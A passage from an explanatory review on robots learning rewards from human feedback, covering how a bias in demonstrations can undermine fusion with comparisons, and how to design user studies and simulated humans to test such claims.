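| Reading the robot's questions | The questions changed what people believed and when they stopped | Whether those beliefs change people's answers |

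### How a bias can make fusion backfire

None of these studies collected several feedback types from the same people, combined them, and measured how much a bias in one type damaged the result. The following invented example illustrates what could happen.

Suppose the person's true weight on distance from the laptop is 1. The system has one estimate from 16 demonstrations, with a standard error of 0.1, and another from four comparisons, with a standard error of 0.2. The usual way to combine them is precision weighting, which weights each estimate by 1 divided by its squared standard error. That gives 100 for the demonstrations and 25 for the comparisons, or shares of 0.8 and 0.2. Combining the evidence with Bayes' rule gives the same weights when both sources have normally distributed errors.

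If neither source is biased, the typical error of the combined estimate is

√(0.8² × 0.1² + 0.2² × 0.2²) ≈ 0.09

Now suppose the demonstrations are biased by 0.5, perhaps because the person moves the cup closer to the laptop than they would want a robot to. The combined estimate is then biased by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and its typical error rises to √(0.4² + 0.09²) ≈ 0.41.

| Evidence used | Typical error with no bias | Typical error if demonstrations are biased by 0.5 |
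| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons alone | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Demonstrations alone | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| Both, with precision weighting | 0.09 | 0.41 |

With the bias, combining both sources doubles the error of using comparisons alone. More demonstrations make this worse. With 64, their standard error falls to 0.05, their share of the weight rises to 94%, and the typical error of the combined estimate grows to 0.47. A simulator whose errors are all random can produce only the results in the middle column, where combining the sources always helps.

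In this example, fusion still beats comparisons alone as long as the bias in the demonstrations is below about 0.22. The harm also depends on which source is biased. If the comparisons were off by 0.5 and the demonstrations were unbiased, the combined error would be only 0.13, because the comparisons have little weight.

The system could check whether the two estimates agree before combining them. With a bias of 0.5 in the demonstrations, they would differ significantly at the 5% level about 60% of the time. But the test doesn't show which estimate is wrong. In the driving study, both were right in a sense, because people drove one way and wanted to be driven another.

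### Can a bias be useful?

Chan and colleagues argue that biases can help a learner that models them correctly, because mistakes can contain information that perfect choices don't. Suppose a path around the laptop is better than the path over it, by either 1 point or 5. Someone who never errs always takes the better path in both cases, so the learner can't tell how much the laptop matters. A noisy person with β = 1 takes the better path 73% of the time if the difference is 1 and 99% of the time if it is 5, so the learner can infer the size of the difference from how often the person errs.

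Chan and colleagues also prove that in some tasks rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while a particular kind of irrational behaviour reveals everything there is to learn about it. They conclude that learning how people err is probably easier than getting them to act rationally, and would be worth the effort.

The invented example supports part of this argument. If the system knows that the demonstrations are biased by 0.5, it can subtract the bias and bring the error back to 0.09. If it knows the direction but corrects by only half the right amount, the error is 0.22, about the same as with comparisons alone. But if it corrects by 0.5 in the wrong direction, the error is 0.80, almost twice the error from ignoring the bias. Chan and colleagues found much the same in simulation.

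Designers can benefit from this only if people's biases are predictable enough. The gap in driving style doesn't look very predictable, since on one task the average difference was in the opposite direction. A system that always drove more defensively than its owner would have given worse results on that task. Lindner and El-Assady say that earlier attempts to learn human biases from data had mixed results.

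Regret is a more encouraging case. This specific formula predicted real choices better than total reward did, and it helped the learner when data was scarce. It can also resolve the ambiguity about points per step, so in that respect real people may be more informative teachers than simulated humans who add up rewards. But this only weakly supports the idea that irrationality helps, because it is sensible to judge a clip by where it leads, and the simulator is wrong to leave that out.

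The attention weights that Merker and colleagues used also helped with real people, but in that test the robot had just told participants what to focus on. Designers can rarely be as sure about a bias that people bring with them. The stronger claim, that a biased person can teach a robot more than a rational one, still rests on theory and on simulations in which the learner knew the exact bias.

A designer who suspects a bias but doesn't know its direction can treat it as extra uncertainty. In the example, this raises the standard error of the demonstrations from 0.1 to 0.51, which cuts their share of the weight to 13%. The combined error is then 0.19 whatever the bias's direction, slightly better than with comparisons alone. This gives up most of the potential benefit of the demonstrations but is much safer than a correction that might go in the wrong direction.

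## How should a claimed advantage be tested with people?

To learn how much harm a bias in one feedback type does, researchers have to collect several types from the same people. But many preference-learning studies include no outside participants. Kharyal and colleagues cite a survey of 45 studies by Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, which found that fewer than half had tested their algorithm with anyone but the authors. Of those that had, 41% included non-experts. The survey reports the number of participants for 18 of the studies with outside participants, and the median is 19 people. It excludes work on language models and papers available only as preprints.

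Robotics conferences seem to expect more testing with people. *Modeling Variation in Human Feedback with User Inputs* (Huang, Aronson and Short, 2024) reviewed 18 papers on robots that learn from feedback, mostly from three such conferences. Fifteen used human teachers, and ten of those also used simulated ones.

But these studies are often small. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, examined 20 papers on robots that work alongside people. They class ten as pilot studies with fewer than 25 participants and only five as large. They say even the large studies didn't recruit the people who would use the robots. Their review can't show how often researchers skip human testing, because it excluded papers that relied entirely on simulated feedback.

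### Test the part that the claim is about

A user study can show that a new method works well without testing its main claim. In the DemPref study, for example, nobody taught the robot with comparisons alone. To test whether adding a feedback type helps, a study should compare the method with a version that lacks that type but has the same learner, features and rule for choosing questions. Hoffman and Zhao (2020), in *A Primer for Conducting Experiments in Human–Robot Interaction*, warn that reviewers often reject studies that compare an innovation with a "strawman" baseline.

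Muslimani and Taylor's user study is a good example of how to test a claimed advantage with people. Their method labels random behaviour with the lowest possible reward and trains the reward network on it before anyone gives feedback. Sixteen people taught one or two simulated balancing tasks, using the PEBBLE algorithm both with and without this step. The step significantly improved either learning speed or final performance on each task. With simulated humans, it had helped significantly in 23 of 36 comparisons and never significantly hurt.

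A test of fusion also needs a third group of sessions, as a control, in which people give a demonstration but the learner ignores it. People who give a demonstration provide data, but they also spend time thinking about the task, which may help them answer later comparisons better. The control can separate these two effects.

### Match the minutes as well as the answers

Two methods can use the same number of answers but require different amounts of human work. Kharyal and colleagues point out that a comparison requires watching two clips and a rating only one, so a person giving comparisons has to watch twice as many clips for the same number of answers.

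The difference is larger for demonstrations. Suppose it takes three minutes to learn the controls of the coffee-carrying arm and give one demonstration. If a comparison takes 20 seconds, the demonstration takes as long as nine comparisons. If a comparison takes 45 seconds, which is how long DemPref took just to generate each question, the demonstration takes only as long as four. A demonstration that provides as much information as six comparisons would therefore save time with the slower system but waste it with the faster one. Researchers should plot performance against both the number of answers and the total minutes, including waiting time.

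The timing of feedback requests can affect how informative the answers are. Coroiu and colleagues had 44 people sort crates in virtual reality and judge whether a robot kept enough distance. The system asked one group for a thumbs up or down after every third delivery, while the other group gave feedback whenever they liked. The prompted group gave 9.2 answers on average and the unprompted group 5.2, with no clear difference in workload. Yet the unprompted answers matched how safe people felt much more closely. The prompts may have encouraged approval because they appeared just as the robot finished a delivery. A study that compares feedback types should therefore keep the timing of requests the same, or treat it as part of the method.

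The order of tasks also affects the results. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues note in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* that tired participants may give worse answers, which puts whatever comes last at a disadvantage. Practice gives later tasks an advantage. When testing demonstrations against comparisons, researchers should have half of the participants start with each. But if a fusion strategy specifies demonstrations first, that order has to stay fixed, and researchers should instead vary the order in which people try the competing methods.

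Four methods can be ordered in 24 ways, but four orders are enough to balance which method follows which. The guide *Within-subjects vs. Between-subjects Designs* explains how to construct such a set, called a balanced Latin square. For methods A to D, the orders are ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB, so each method directly follows every other method exactly once.

Balancing the order cancels practice effects only if they are about equally strong in both directions. Someone who demonstrates first may understand the task better when they reach the comparisons-only session, while someone who starts with comparisons may learn less that helps with the later demonstration. The results would then understate what the demonstration adds. Hoffman and Zhao recommend a practice run and long breaks, sometimes of several days. Researchers can also analyse only the first method each person used, but this requires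 far more participants.

### Whose reward counts?

Researchers can calculate regret only if they assign the reward, as Merker and colleagues did in the coffee task. Muslimani and Taylor told participants that a pole should swing up and balance, and advised them to prefer the clip in which the pole swung higher, even if both attempts were bad.

But people who follow one set of instructions will try to express the same goal through every feedback type. The study therefore can't reveal conflicts like the one found among drivers, who drove one way but wanted their car to drive another. Such conflicts are one of the main reasons to doubt that fusion will work outside simulation, so a study that removes them is an easy test of fusion.

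These conflicts can appear if participants teach the robot what they themselves want. Besides asking for ratings, researchers can then withhold some of each person's comparisons from the learner and check how many of those choices each learned reward predicts. These choices are harder to skew than ratings because participants can't tell which answer favours which method.

The score needs a ceiling, since people don't always agree with themselves. Suppose someone sees some of the pairs twice and gives the same answer 82% of the time. If they make random mistakes at a rate e, their two answers match with probability

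(1 − e)² + e²

which is 0.82 when e is 0.1. Even a perfect reward function would then predict only 90% of their choices, so a method that predicts 85% is doing very well.

However, if a person's demonstrations and comparisons imply different preferences, testing on held-out comparisons treats the comparisons as correct. Testing on held-out demonstrations would have the opposite bias. Showing people the behaviour each method produces is closer to the robot's purpose, but most people will judge only a few examples.

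Neither a study with an assigned reward nor one with people's own wishes is enough to support a claim about fusion. It is probably best to run both with the same people. If a combination of feedback types works with an assigned reward but not with people's own wishes, a likely cause is that the feedback types conflict. Another possible cause is that people find their own wishes harder to express.

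### How many people are enough?

Suppose each participant uses two methods, and the researchers calculate the difference in score for each person. The size of the advantage, d, is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. The usual test calculates

t = d × √n

for n people. With 15 people, t must exceed 2.14 to be significant at the 5% level, so the observed d must be at least 0.55. If the true advantage were exactly 0.55, the study would miss it about half the time, because the observed value is about as likely to fall below the true one as above it. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, which is the usual target for statistical power, the true advantage must be about 0.78.

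| Participants | Advantage detected 80% of the time | People who would do better with the better method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 1.28 standard deviations | 90% |
| 15 | 0.78 | 78% |
| 34 | 0.50 | 69% |
| 199 | 0.20 | 58% |

The last column assumes that the differences follow a normal distribution. A study with seven people, like the one by Ghosal and colleagues, can reliably detect only an advantage that nearly everyone would share. Even with 15 people, as in the DemPref study, the advantage has to be large to be detected reliably.

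Testing each method on different people requires many more participants. In a worked example by Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues (2022), in *Have I Got the Power?*, detecting an advantage of 0.46 standard deviations takes 40 people if everyone tries both methods and 152 if each person tries one. The two figures aren't strictly equivalent, because the standard deviation is of each person's difference between methods in the first design and of scores in the second. Bartlett and colleagues found such calculations in only 5 of 68 papers with human experiments at two conferences on human-robot interaction.

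A finding of no significant difference counts against a claimed advantage only when the whole confidence interval lies below the smallest advantage that would matter in practice. Suppose 15 people do better with fusion by 0.3 standard deviations on average. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.25 to 0.85, so fusion could be slightly harmful or very helpful. If the true advantage were 0.5 standard deviations, a study of this size would still find no significant difference 56% of the time.

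Small studies also make significant results look too good. With seven people, the observed advantage must be at least 0.92 to be significant. If the true advantage is 0.5, every significant result in the right direction exaggerates it by more than 80%. Bartlett and colleagues advise describing such a result as a possible effect whose true size may be smaller.

### What simulation does well

Kaufmann and colleagues argue that simulated feedback should remain a core part of evaluation, because it is cheap and allows consistent comparisons. In their simulations, for example, Muslimani and Taylor tested four algorithms with and without their new step on nine tasks, repeating each combination five times, for a total of 360 runs. Each session with a human participant covered two runs and lasted 60 to 90 minutes. At that rate, repeating the simulations with people would take 180 to 270 hours. It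 would probably take far longer, because the researchers chose tasks for the user study that needed little feedback.

Researchers can also run the same simulated person with and without a demonstration. No human study can do this, because a person who has given a demonstration can't forget it. Researchers can use simulation to discard weak ideas and find the conditions under which a method should fail, then test the most important cases with participants.

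### Build simulated humans from recordings

Simulations would be more useful if their errors were based on those people make. Huang and colleagues provide a way to do this for approval and disapproval. They started with an oracle and changed its feedback along five dimensions. To see how each dimension affects learning, they trained a simulated taxi to pick up and drop off a passenger. They then measured the same dimensions in 22 people who gave feedback on a robot arm trying to catch a small robot under a cup.

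| Dimension | What it measures | What people did | Effect on the simulated taxi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency | How many actions receive feedback | About half of the participants skipped some actions | Less feedback slowed learning |
| Delay | How long feedback takes | Nobody responded instantly | Longer delays slowed learning |
| Strictness | How good an action must be to earn approval | Most were more lenient than the oracle | With lenient teachers, learning got worse and eventually failed |
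| Bias | Whether approval is more common than good actions | 90% leaned slightly toward approval | Little effect, unless the teacher only ever approved |
| Accuracy | How many actions receive correct feedback | Lower than the oracle's | More errors slowed learning |

For example, the formula for bias is

bias = ½ + ½ × (share of actions approved − share of actions that were optimal)

If 40% of the arm's moves are optimal and someone approves of 60%, their bias is 0.6, where 0.5 is neutral.

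Asking people to describe their own feedback is a poor substitute for recording it. Participants used sliders to make a simulated teacher behave as they thought they had. Their settings for bias correlated with their recorded behaviour (ρ = 0.63), but their settings for delay, strictness and accuracy showed no significant correlation.

The five measurements overlap, so builders of simulators can't simply add them all to an oracle. Accuracy counts a missing answer as wrong, so someone who responds to half of the actions can't score above 50%, even if every response is correct. A lenient teacher who approves of the second-best action also loses accuracy. A simulator that applied the measured frequency, strictness and accuracy separately would count some errors two or three times. It would be safer to fit all the settings together, then check whether the simulated teacher reproduces recordings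 that weren't used in the fitting.

The model also treats each person's behaviour as constant, but one participant reported tolerating failed catches at first and becoming stricter later. Huang and colleagues did not test whether algorithms developed with their simulated teachers work better with people.

For fusion, the most important addition would be a simulated human whose feedback types express different rewards. The simplest version uses two sets of weights:

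weights for demonstrations = weights for comparisons + gap

Researchers could estimate the gap by having the same people give both feedback types on the same task and fitting a reward to each. They would need to measure how much the gap varies between people as well as its average, since some students in the driving study preferred a more defensive style and others didn't. They would also have to subtract the variation caused by random errors, or the simulated conflict between the feedback types would be too large.

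Researchers could then increase the gap from zero until adding demonstrations no longer helps. If the gap measured in people is well below this point, the simulation predicts that fusion will work for most of them, and a user study can test this prediction. Researchers could also check whether the simulator ranks several methods in the same order as people do, as in the Q-OIL study, but on tasks they did not use to fit the simulator.

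### A protocol for one claim

One claimed advantage is that demonstrations plus comparisons beat comparisons alone. A convincing test could use the coffee-carrying arm and three conditions, each with 15 minutes of teaching.

| Condition | What the person does | What the learner uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons only | Answers comparisons throughout | The comparisons |
| Demonstration plus comparisons | Practises the controls, gives one demonstration, then answers comparisons | Both |
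| Demonstration ignored | The same | The comparisons |

If practice and demonstration take three minutes and comparisons take 20 seconds each, people answer 45 comparisons in the first condition and 36 in the other two. All three conditions use the same features, learner and rule for choosing questions. The researchers set β for each feedback type beforehand, using a pilot with different people, so that the learner doesn't give clumsy demonstrations too much weight.

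Thirty-six people try all three conditions, six in each of the six possible orders. In the first session, they teach the robot how they want their coffee carried. On another day, they repeat the conditions with a reward the researchers assign. The session on people's own wishes comes first because the assigned reward might influence what they say they want.

The main measure is how many of a person's answers to 40 new comparisons each learned reward predicts. Each person answers these comparisons in the first session, after teaching. The researchers also repeat ten pairs to estimate the highest accuracy a learned reward could reach, since people may answer the same pair differently. The main measure may slightly favour learning from comparisons alone, which makes a result in favour of the demonstration more convincing.

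**Other measures** are regret in the second session, workload, and a blind choice between the robot's learned behaviours, shown in layouts not used for teaching. The researchers also compare the conditions after 36 comparisons each, to see whether a demonstration helps when the time it takes is ignored.

Suppose an improvement of 5 percentage points is the smallest worth having, and individual differences have a standard deviation of 10 points. The study then has an 83% chance of detecting a true improvement of 5 points. If a pilot shows a larger spread, the researchers need more people. Hoffman and Zhao recommend pre-registration, which means publishing the hypotheses, sample size and analysis plan before collecting data. Here, that plan should include the result that would refute the claim:

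| Average advantage of adding the demonstration | 95% confidence interval | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than about 3.4 points | Entirely above 0 | Supported |
| About 1.6 to 3.4 points | Includes both 0 and 5 | Unresolved |
| Less than about 1.6 points | Entirely below 5 | Refuted, because any benefit is too small to matter |

If adding the demonstration truly made no difference, the study would have about an 83% chance of refuting the claim. A refutation would apply only to this task and these controls, so someone with a better joystick could fairly ask for another test.

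If people do just as well in the condition where the learner ignores their demonstration, the benefit probably came from practice with the task, and the claim about combining feedback fails even though the method performed better. If the demonstration reduces regret under the assigned reward but makes the learner worse at predicting people's own choices, their demonstrations and comparisons probably reflect different preferences.
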